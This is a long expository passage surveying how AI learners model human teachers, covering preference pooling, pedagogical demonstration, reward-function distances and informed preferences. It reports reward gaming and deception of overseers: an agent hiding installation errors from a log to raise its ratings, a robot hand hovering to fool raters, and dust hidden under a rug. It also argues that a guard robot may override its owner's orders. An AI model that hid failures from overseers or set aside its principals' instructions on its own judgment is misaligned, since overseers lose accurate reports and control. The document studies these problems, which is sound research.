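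The groups were small, and the tests counted individual choices, so a few unusual people could have swayed some results. People who learned to add up rewards in the original game followed the summed-reward model more closely, but a learner that used this model did worse with their choices than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what summed reward can reveal. Even a perfect match between the teacher and the learner's assumptions is therefore of limited use if those assumptions discard information the learner needs.

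### Many teachers, one score

A company that trains a language model usually pools choices from many people and fits a single reward to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data. Examples include who is choosing, what day it is, and which instructions the person received.

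Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students on low incomes. Suppose that essay tips are worth 1 to everyone, and that information about the grant is worth 0 to the 80 per cent who are well off and 20 to everyone else. The grant information is then worth 4 on average. But 80 per cent of people choose the tips, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the tips the higher reward. The formula treats the split as if one person with a mild preference for essay tips had sometimes chosen the other answer by mistake.

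Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count if the learner has unlimited data and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins, on average, against the other options.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70 per cent. C averages 20 per cent. The learner therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to both B and C. Without C, A would have come first, so the order of A and B depends on which other answers people compared.

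The majority could also get the result it wants by lying. If its members say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. A teacher model that treats their choices as honest but noisy does not account for this.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others whether it avoided harm, with no record of which criterion each rater had used. The method detected the conflict between the two aims. Marking down answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour "jailbroken" answers, which users get by bypassing a chatbot's safety training with trick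 prompts.

No method can recover everything from separate choices between pairs, though. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50:50, as it would if everyone chose at random. A learner can tell the two cases apart only if people rank all three answers, because only random choosers would ever put B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that rankings of at least three answers are necessary to identify the different types of rater.

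Pooling preferences can even produce a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives an example in which three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, which loses the majority preferences. An alternative is to learn the probability of each choice directly, without rewards, and then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

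### Do choices obey the formula?

The delivery van experiments mostly tested what goes into the formula and assumed that the formula itself was correct. A stricter test checks a condition that holds for Bradley-Terry and every other model in which choices come from one fixed set of values plus independent noise. Under this condition, if people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

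*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this test to choices made by language models, including choices between the outcomes of moral dilemmas. Every model violated the condition on every set of questions, by more than chance could explain. This is a problem for developers who replace human judges with language models, since they often fit Bradley-Terry to the models' judgements too. The result doesn't settle how people choose, because a language model trained on text from millions of writers may well be less consistent than any one of them.

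Ties are a further difficulty. The formula can express a tie by giving two answers equal rewards, but trained reward models seldom do so. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers. One leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Under Bradley-Terry, this gap would mean that people choose Farah over Djokovic about once in 66 million comparisons. The model also scored Farah slightly below Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year.

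A language model in training can learn to exploit such differences. In one simulation, Viswanathan and colleagues mixed a reward for following instructions with a smaller, irrelevant reward for style, and the model learned to improve its style at the expense of following instructions. Sorting the scores into a few levels, so that nearly equal answers counted as ties, largely prevented this.

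## How should a learner allow for what the teacher intends and can see?

A Boltzmann-rational teacher tends to choose what they prefer, and the learner infers their preferences from the choice. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may instead choose whatever the learner will understand best, as people did when they used treats to teach a cartoon dog which steps were right. A teacher who saw only part of what the learner did may also respond to something that never happened. To interpret such teachers correctly, a learner has to consider what they are trying to do and what they believe.

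### Examples that help the learner

Suppose someone points to the second of three places on a shelf to teach a robot where cups may go. The permitted places start at the left, so the robot must choose between allowing only the first place, the first two, or all three. Pointing to the second place rules out the first option, and if the robot considers nothing else, the other two are equally likely. But a helpful person who wanted to allow all three would probably have pointed to the third place, so the first two are the better guess.

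Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this reasoning with two equations. Here h is what the teacher wants to convey and d is the set of examples they choose:

P_teacher(d | h) is proportional to P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) is proportional to P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right answer, and the learner interprets the examples assuming that the teacher does this. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher is equally likely to choose any correct example. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1.

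Each equation depends on the result of the other, but we can start with the naive learner and repeat the two steps until the answers settle. With α at 1, a person who wants to allow two places on the shelf points to the second 60 per cent of the time, and a person who wants to allow all three points to it 27 per cent of the time. A learner that takes this into account raises its probability for "two places" from 50 to 69 per cent. Another round raises it to 77 per cent, and further rounds bring it towards 100. In the limit, the person always points to the last permitted place, and the learner always infers the correct number of places.

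Shafto and colleagues tested the theory with the rectangle game. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to show a learner where it is. The computer labels each point as inside or outside. The theory predicts that a teacher marking two inside points will put them in opposite corners, because the learner can then draw the smallest rectangle that contains both. It also predicts that an outside point will lie just beyond the edge. Eighteen students each taught 30 rectangles, using two points for each. After adjustment for area, 87 per cent of their inside points were in the corners, and 97 per cent of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

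Other students played the learner. Those who saw two inside points and believed a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. The theory's predictions were less accurate for one inside and one outside point, where only people who had already played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner.

In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines that a teacher had picked, often a short, a medium and a long one, while others saw a random selection. Separately, the researchers varied what they told people about the lines' source. People who thought a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. Those who saw a teacher's lines but believed they were random accepted the widest range, presumably because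 they took the teacher's extremes for ordinary members of the category.

### Showing a task and doing it

A person can also adapt a demonstration to a learner. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 59 people move around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Someone who moves right along the bottom and then up could be heading for the lower right corner until they turn, whereas going up first makes the goal clear sooner. People showing the task took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it.

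In a second task, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. A learner that expects efficient behaviour can't explain these detours well, but it can still infer from them which tiles are safe. Ho and colleagues report that even standard inverse reinforcement learning did better when it learned from people showing the task than from people doing it.

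*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a cooperative game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the same reward from it, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The paper proves that the best demonstration in such a game is not always the best way to do the task.

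In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that assumes the person chooses this way infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. Making one of each gives a higher total for anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

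Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a map. An expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while an instructive teacher visited other good areas too. Over 500 random reward functions, a robot using Ziebart and colleagues' method learned better from the instructive teacher on every measure. It learned best when it was set to expect a moderate amount of error from the teacher, since a robot set to expect none can't distinguish between goals with the same best route.

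These results are about ideal teachers. Solving the game fully means computing both players' policies together, as if someone could program the person too, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may also find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, since teaching requires them to think about how the robot learns.

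### Which mistake is safer?

A designer often won't know whether people will teach deliberately. A literal teacher simply pursues the goal, while a deliberate teacher acts so that a literal learner will understand. The learner can assume either kind of teacher. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares mistaking a deliberate teacher for a literal one with the reverse mistake.

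In one example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is, a literal teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a deliberate teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and then sees the person take the pavement, that probability rises to 67 per cent if it assumes a literal teacher and to 100 per cent if it assumes a deliberate one.

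To see the effect of each mistake, suppose the robot gains 2 by crossing the grass if this is acceptable, loses 2 if it isn't, and gets 0 for keeping off. It can also ask first, which reduces its reward by 0.5. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal learner calculates that asking is worthwhile, while the other learner calculates that it isn't and keeps off.

| Teacher | Learner assumes | Robot's average payoff |
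|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Deliberate | 1 |
| Deliberate | Literal | 0.75 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.625 |
| Literal | Deliberate | 0.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The learner that expects deliberate teaching is by definition the best one for a deliberate teacher, so replacing it with a literal learner can't help. With a literal learner, a deliberate teacher does at least as well as a literal teacher, because the deliberate teacher adapts to that learner. The literal learner is the best one for a literal teacher, so replacing it with one that expects deliberate teaching can't help either.

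The literal assumption is therefore safer in that its worst case is no worse, but it is not necessarily better on average. In the grass example, the robot that assumes deliberate teaching does better on average if more than a third of its teachers are deliberate, so the choice depends on how people actually teach.

Milli and Dragan tested this on the coloured-tile demonstrations. Each learner had to guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours the person had in mind. As the theorem predicts, the learner that assumed deliberate teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the other learner with people who were showing the task, though not significantly. With simulated teachers who followed the model of deliberate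 teaching exactly, the learner that assumed such teaching did better.

Part of the reason may be that not everyone who tries to teach does it in the way the model predicts. The deliberate model was the better description for only 70 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the learner that assumed deliberate teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal learner was hardly affected. But at 90 per cent it would still have been more accurate than the literal learner, so people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

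The learner did no better when given a model that blended literal and deliberate behaviour, although this model predicted people better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. In a household version of their example, someone wants tea on three mornings and coffee on six. They reach for the kettle on two of the tea mornings and a mug on the other. They reach for a mug on two of the coffee mornings and the coffee grinder on the other four. One model matches these proportions exactly. Another wrongly predicts that they reach for a mug on two out of three coffee mornings.

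With either model, the robot can identify the drink when the person reaches for the kettle or the grinder. If the robot starts each morning at even odds and the person reaches for a mug, the accurate model keeps the odds even, while the inaccurate one gives coffee a probability of two thirds. Coffee is the right answer on two of the three mornings when the person reaches for a mug, so the inaccurate model does better, because its error happens to cancel the robot's mistaken belief that tea is as common as coffee. If the robot knew how often this person drinks coffee, the accurate model would do better.

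### When it helps to assume deliberate teaching

Other experiments are more favourable to learners that expect a deliberate teacher. In *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), 39 people taught rules about text, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples that did or did not fit. Many of them paired a correct example with a near miss, such as 12345 with 1234. Ouyang and Frank then gave these lessons to two programs, one of which expected helpful examples. That program did at least as well as the other at every setting, and at some settings its accuracy was 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the other.

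This program's task was easier than that of the one with the coloured tiles. It chose between only three rules at a time, and its model teacher selected from lessons written by real people, which probably kept the model close to human teaching. Ouyang and Frank also warn that a teacher's mistakes could do more harm to a learner that expects help. On average, 6.6 per cent of the examples in their study had the wrong label.

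Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, used programs as both teacher and learner. They found that learning was faster, especially from few demonstrations, when the teacher was trained to give clear demonstrations and the learner was trained to interpret them. Suppose a green block lies beside a red one, and the goal is to have the blue block next to the green one. If the teacher moves the blue block over, it ends up near both, so the learner can't tell which one matters. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. Since the researchers designed the two programs to work together, the result shows what is possible when the learner's model of the teacher is accurate, but not whether that model fits human teachers.

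Human learners benefit more from a demonstration intended to teach than from being told that the demonstrator intends to teach. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), new participants watched the coloured-tile demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task, but only 1.14 times as high when the instructions said that the demonstrator was trying to show them. Designers can therefore get much of the benefit by asking human teachers to teach, even if the learner still interprets them literally.

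### Feedback on something that didn't happen

Even a willing teacher can fail if they and the learner see the world differently. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study learners that lack some of the features the teacher cares about. For example, a robot that can't tell crystal from plastic may watch someone handle glasses carefully without being able to represent why. They propose that the teacher improve how the learner represents the world, as well as demonstrate the task.

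The teacher may also be mistaken about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and people approved. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball and honestly reported what they thought they saw. A learner that treats their approval as a judgment of what the hand really did will learn to hover in front of the ball.

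*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper by Lang and colleagues, gives an example in which an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a person who sees an empty log has to guess whether the agent hid an error.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how this affects training. After one successful installation, the agent can stop, which is worth 0, or try to install a second program, which works half the time. A working program is worth 3 to the person and a broken one −5, so trying is worth −1 on average and the agent should stop. The person rates what they believe happened. When the log contains nothing about a second program, they think there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so they rate it −0.5 (10 per cent of −5).

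| What the agent does | True value on average | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries, with errors visible | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −1 | 1.25 |

An agent that maximises ratings will try the second program and hide the errors. The person is somewhat suspicious, but is just as suspicious of an agent that stops honestly. Lang and Forré cite studies in which language models similarly led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

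### Modelling what the teacher believes

If the learner knew that the person thought the hand was holding the ball, it could credit the approval to grasping and learn the right task from the mistaken feedback. Lang and Forré build a theory on this idea. Like Abbeel and Ng, they treat what a person values as a weighted sum of features, which here are high-level properties that the person cares about:

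true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much the person likes it)

feedback = sum of (how far the person believes each feature is present × how much they like it)

A *human belief model* specifies which features the person thinks in terms of, how strongly each one is present in any behaviour, and what the person will believe after any observation. That covers everything in these two lines except how much the person likes each feature. The learner infers this from the model and the feedback, then uses it to evaluate what it actually did.

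Suppose the learner in the software example knows that when the log is blank, the person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the program failed. The person's rating of −0.5 must then be a tenth of the rating they would give a program they knew was broken, so that rating is −5. The learner knows which blank logs followed a failure, so it counts each of those as −5 instead of −0.5 and concludes that it should stop. It can work this out even if the person has never seen an error message.

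This fails if the person never suspects anything. They then rate every blank log at 0, and if they also never see an error message, any value for a broken program fits the feedback. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. The belief model is complete, and the ambiguity disappears, if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the person's beliefs about different observations. Here, a 10 per cent belief in failure is enough, because multiplying it by ten gives the feature for a complete failure.

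The method depends heavily on the learner getting the person's beliefs right. If the learner thought the person's suspicion was 20 per cent when it was really 10, it would put the value of a broken program at −2.5. Trying the second program would then seem worth 0.25, and the agent would make the wrong choice again.

The 2024 paper represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré think features are more realistic, but they admit that nobody has a list of the features a person uses. They therefore allow a substitute belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If the substitute is also complete, the learner can use it to recover the person's values. Coverage holds if a linear map can translate the substitute's features into the person's in a way that agrees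 with the person's beliefs.

Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Researchers have used linear maps to translate the internal states of language models into concepts people can interpret, which gives some reason to think such a network contains the features a person uses. But the proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it. Besides the concepts a particular person uses, the network would have to capture what that person believes about the learner's behaviour, including any mistaken beliefs.

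### Wishes that seem too obvious to mention

A person's picture of the task also affects what they leave out of an instruction. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. They might want to see both, but they don't say so because they think every route goes that way. An agent that knows about the metro can follow the instruction by sending them that way, and they would miss the sights they hoped to see.

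Tulli and colleagues call a place a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. Any bottleneck in the user's picture of the task could be an unstated wish. To test whether a place is a bottleneck, the agent plans as if going there carried a large penalty and reaching the goal earned a small reward. If the best plan still has a positive value, some route avoids the place, so it isn't a bottleneck.

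The agent doesn't know exactly how the user pictures the task, so it collects the bottlenecks from every picture the user might have. If one plan can include them all, it follows that plan without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual bottlenecks, choosing its questions to minimise the expected cost of asking. The user must recognise an unstated wish when asked about it, which is easier than listing all such wishes in advance.

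An agent that goes everywhere the user may have expected to go assumes that each place is either wanted or harmless. A tourist in a hurry might have been glad to hear about the metro, but this agent would take them across the river without asking.

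## By what standard is one teacher model better than another?

In the delivery-van experiments, Knox and colleagues compared teacher models by how well they predicted people's choices. Cederborg and colleagues instead ranked several interpretations of the same button presses by Pac-Man's score. These two standards can conflict, as when Milli and Dragan's learner did no better with the model that predicted people best.

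Cederborg argues that we can compare teacher models because we know the learner's purpose, which is to do what the teacher wants. Every model of a real person is wrong, but some are "more wrong than others" for that purpose. This leaves open how to measure the difference. A researcher could measure how well a model predicts the teacher's next signals, how close the inferred reward function is to the true one, how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward, or how highly that behaviour ranks according to the teacher's informed preferences.

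An example adapted from Cederborg and Oudeyer shows how these standards differ. A cleaning robot can remove the dust from a room or sweep it under the rug. The teacher comes home later and presses plus if the room looks clean. In one teacher model, the teacher wants the room to look clean, perhaps because guests are coming, while in another the teacher wants it to be clean but can't see under the rug.

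Suppose a room that looks clean is worth 2 to either teacher, and a room with no dust is worth another 8 to the one who cares about dust. Removing the dust takes time and energy worth 3, and hiding it takes time and energy worth 1.

| What the teacher wants | Remove the dust | Hide it | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean room | 10 − 3 = 7 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| A room that looks clean | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

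Suppose the real teacher wants a clean room. A robot that uses the first model in this table removes the dust, and a robot that uses the other model hides it.

### Predicting the teacher's next signal

Testing a model's predictions requires only a record of what the teacher did. Researchers can fit each model to part of the record and see how much probability it assigns to the rest. A learner can make a similar comparison using Bayes' rule.

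A prediction depends on both how the teacher gives signals and what they want, so, as Cederborg and Oudeyer point out, any test of a hypothesis about the signals relies on the learner's current guess about the task. Someone who praises a poor basketball shot may be encouraging the player, or may have wanted the ball to land there.

In the dust example, prediction can't separate the two models, because both predict a plus whenever the room looks clean, whether the dust is in the bin or under the rug. If each gives that plus a probability of 95 per cent, seeing it multiplies the odds between them by 1, so even a hundred unwatched cleanings leave the odds unchanged.

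Cederborg and Oudeyer describe the general case, in which rival hypotheses imply different actions but make identical predictions about everything the learner can observe. The learner can then do no better than weigh the hypotheses by their prior probabilities, which more of the same data cannot correct. If the robot starts with even odds that the teacher cares about hidden dust, removing the dust is worth 3 on average and hiding it is worth 1, so the robot should remove it. If it starts with a probability below one in four, it should hide the dust.

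A model can also predict well because it is accurate about things that don't matter. Cederborg and Oudeyer give the example of two programs that detect a teacher's emotions, one of which misses anger and boredom while the other misses disappointment and fear. They could be equally accurate overall, but one might be much more useful for working out what the teacher wants.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

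If researchers know the true reward function, they can compare it with the one the learner inferred. Subtracting one from the other can misjudge which learner did better. Suppose the true values of removing, hiding and leaving the dust are 7, 1 and 0. One robot infers 70, 10 and 0, and another infers −1, 1 and 0. If each set of three numbers is treated as a point in space, the first robot's values are about 64 away from the true ones and the second's are only 8 away, but the first robot removes the dust, which is the best action, while the second hides it.

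*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the distance between reward functions can mislead. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive number moves it as far away as we like without changing which behaviour it ranks highest. Shrinking a reward function and its exact opposite towards zero brings them as close together as we like, although they rank behaviours in opposite orders.

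Reward functions can also differ in a less obvious way without recommending different behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it goes from a table to the kitchen. Another reward function gives it 6 for going to the kitchen and takes away 5 when it returns. Every round trip is worth 1 under both. This is an example of potential shaping, which gives each place s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

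γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the example, and Φ is the potential, which is 5 in the kitchen and 0 at the table. The robot gains reward by going somewhere with a high potential and loses it again by leaving. If γ is below 1 and the robot acts forever, the changes add up to an amount that depends only on where it started, so its actions can't affect the total.

Praise of this form would not have kept the robot dog circling through the flowerbed, because the penalties for moving away from the house would have cancelled out the rewards for approaching it. Cederborg notes that the experiments with the dog give little reason to expect people to give such feedback, even if they care only about where the dog ends up.

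Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance that ignores these differences. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward function R into a standard form:

standard reward = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ × m(s′) − γ × M

In this formula, m(s) is the average reward for leaving s when the action and the destination are random, and M is the average of m over all places. Raising the potential of a place lowers every reward for leaving it, and therefore m(s), by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term with m(s′) likewise cancels the change in rewards for arriving at a place.

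For the table and the kitchen, counting staying put as a move, the two reward functions come out identical:

| Move | First reward function | Second reward function | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the table | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Table to kitchen | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen to table | 0 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The next step uses the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 if one is the mirror image of the other. The distance is

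√((1 − ρ) / 2)

This distance runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so when we apply this step to the three dust options, the robot that inferred 70, 10 and 0 is at distance 0 from the truth. The robot that inferred −1, 1 and 0 is at 0.95. Mathematicians call such a measure a pseudometric. Unlike a true metric, it can be zero for functions that aren't identical, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, and we need that property here.

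### What EPIC and STARC can guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the inferred and true reward functions limits how much true reward a robot can lose by behaving optimally for the inferred one. This holds even if the robot acts in an environment that works differently from the one where it learned, as long as the measurement covered the moves the robot will make there.

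Researchers tested a measure of the distance between reward functions in a simulated maze where a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. A reward function learned from comparisons was about 0.07 from the true one, and a program trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning were at 0.57 and 0.78, and programs trained on them did badly. The order was the same when they moved the wall. The simulated teacher's data came from the true reward, so the experiment tested the distance measure and not a model of real people.

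The condition about coverage matters because, without it, a bad reward function can appear close to the true one. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one except that it gave a larger reward near a spot on the wrong side of the wall. Mirage was only 0.017 from the true one when measured over random moves, which seldom reached that spot, and almost zero over an expert's moves. The distance rose to 0.40 over a mixture of random and expert moves, which did reach it. A program trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the programs trained on the other reward functions.

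Testing on too wide a range of moves causes a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on moves unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Some of these moves may be impossible, such as jumping straight from one room to another. The paper proposes a distance that accounts for how the environment works.

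Skalse and colleagues extend this with a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). When an action has uncertain results, only its average reward affects which behaviour is best. If a robot's mop leaves the floor dry half the time, a reward of 2 for a dry floor and 0 for a wet one is equivalent to a reward of 1 either way. Unlike EPIC, STARC treats these two reward functions as the same. It also ignores rewards for impossible moves, because they never contribute to an average.

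One version of STARC works as follows:

1. Choose any policy, such as acting at random.
2. Replace the reward for each action with its advantage over that policy, the quantity that COACH's teachers were supposed to report.
3. Divide all the results by their overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of numbers.

The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. In that worst case, training moves the robot to the worst policy that still scores higher than the old one under the inferred reward. Gleave and colleagues' guarantee covers only optimal policies, which real training may never reach.

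In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, EPIC's correlation with the true reward lost was 0.78, and a comparable STARC distance reached 0.86. Measuring size differently in steps 3 and 4 raised STARC's correlation slightly, to 0.87, but one such change cut EPIC's to 0.05. In a simulation of a robot arm, sampling errors added up, so a STARC distance that should have been 0 came out at about 0.9, although the reward functions were still in the right order. These distances are therefore better for ranking teacher models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

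The choice between EPIC and STARC also depends on where the robot will be used. EPIC is designed to ignore how the world works, because a move that is impossible in the laboratory may be possible in someone's home. Skalse and colleagues answer that a designer can instead measure STARC in the new setting, but this requires access to that setting.

Both distances require the true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without it, they suggest comparing inferred reward functions with one another, reasoning that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes. But programs that all mistake a teacher's candy habit for a considered preference will infer nearly the same incorrect reward function.

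### Scoring the behaviour

A more direct test is to let the learner act and add up the true reward. For the teacher who wants a clean room, the robot that removes the dust scores 7 and the one that hides it scores 1. An error in the teacher model lowers the score only if it changes what the robot does.

The Pac-Man study used this standard. Cederborg and colleagues tuned the learner's settings without human labels, so the settings did not favour one reading of the labels over another. They also compared scores during learning, because the final scores would not have differed between the teacher models.

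A score also covers the whole learning system, including parts unrelated to the teacher. Gleave and colleagues point out that a program can infer the right reward and still score badly because its training failed. It can also score well with the wrong reward. Suppose someone prefers destination A to B and B to C, but the robot has inferred that they prefer C to B. It still goes to A and gets a perfect score, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the person likes least.

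Another of their examples is a grid with a cliff. Two reward functions recommend the same path along it if every move succeeds, but if the robot sometimes slips, one of them recommends a safer path further from the edge. Testing the robot's behaviour only where every move succeeds would miss this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two functions, 0.27, reveals it.

The larger limitation is that researchers can calculate the score exactly only where they know the true reward, which in practice means in simulation. A programmer wrote Pac-Man's point values, but nobody can look up the 7 and the 1 for a real person's living room, so we have to go back to what that person would want.

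### What the teacher would want if they knew

Cederborg and Oudeyer's standard for real teachers is informed preferences. They define these separately for each choice that the learner faces:

1. Take the actions that the learner could choose from in the present situation.
2. Collect everything the teacher doesn't know or understand but would consider relevant to that choice if they were aware of it. This includes facts, concepts, consequences, other possible strategies and corrections of misunderstandings.
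3. Imagine a version of the teacher who has acquired all of it.
4. Ask this informed version which actions would be best for the actual, uninformed teacher.

The resulting ranking of the actions is the teacher's informed preferences. The informed version of the teacher also decides how to divide behaviour into actions, whether into single movements or whole sequences.

Their example of a robot guard shows the reason for the last step most clearly. Steve expects a man named Bill to break into his building, and has bought an expensive robot to film Bill so that he can get revenge by showing the police the video. One night a masked burglar, clearly much taller than Bill, drives in. The robot hides, sets off the alarm and sends Steve a video feed. Steve orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, gives it a strongly negative rating for hiding, and tells it to move forward.

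If the robot obeys, the burglar will see and take it, and the video will be useless to Steve because the burglar isn't Bill. Steve would presumably consider this relevant. If nothing else matters to him, and he would want the robot to stay hidden if he knew this, then hiding is right, even though it goes against both his orders and his rating.

In a second version, Steve may never find out that the burglar wasn't Bill unless the robot moves. Suppose knowing this is worth 8 to him, and keeping the robot, which he would lose if it moved, is worth 5. Moving is then worth 3 more to the actual Steve than hiding. An informed Steve would already know that it wasn't Bill, so if he were choosing for himself, he would want the robot to hide so that he could keep it. A learner that asked what an informed Steve would want for himself would therefore hide, and the actual Steve might never learn something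 he needs to know.

### Objections to informed preferences

An obvious objection is that nobody can observe them. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept this and add a harder case. Suppose that by moving forward the robot would crush a butterfly that would otherwise distract Steve while he is driving the next day and cause a fatal accident. The robot should then move forward, but it has no way to predict this. They reply that every robot in the real world faces unpredictable consequences, including one that only collects button presses, and that each has to make its best guess.

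They also argue that a simpler standard only moves the difficulty to choosing the standard. A robot that minimises dust can measure its success exactly, but it would score perfectly by burning down the building. Someone still has to judge whether the amount of dust was a suitable standard, and the robot's objective gives it no reason to correct an unsuitable one. This reply convinces me that a measurable standard isn't automatically better, but it doesn't make informed preferences any easier to measure.

 

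Informing someone may also change what they want. If Steve understood why his brain makes him want revenge, he might give it up, and if he understood the effects of overcrowded prisons, he might not want to send Bill to one. Cederborg and Oudeyer allow for both possibilities. A critic could say that the robot would then serve a wiser stranger instead of its owner. Having the informed Steve judge on behalf of the actual Steve accounts for their different needs, such as the actual Steve's need for information, but not for a change in values. The definition does, however, allow only changes that follow from knowledge Steve himself would consider relevant, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of wisdom.

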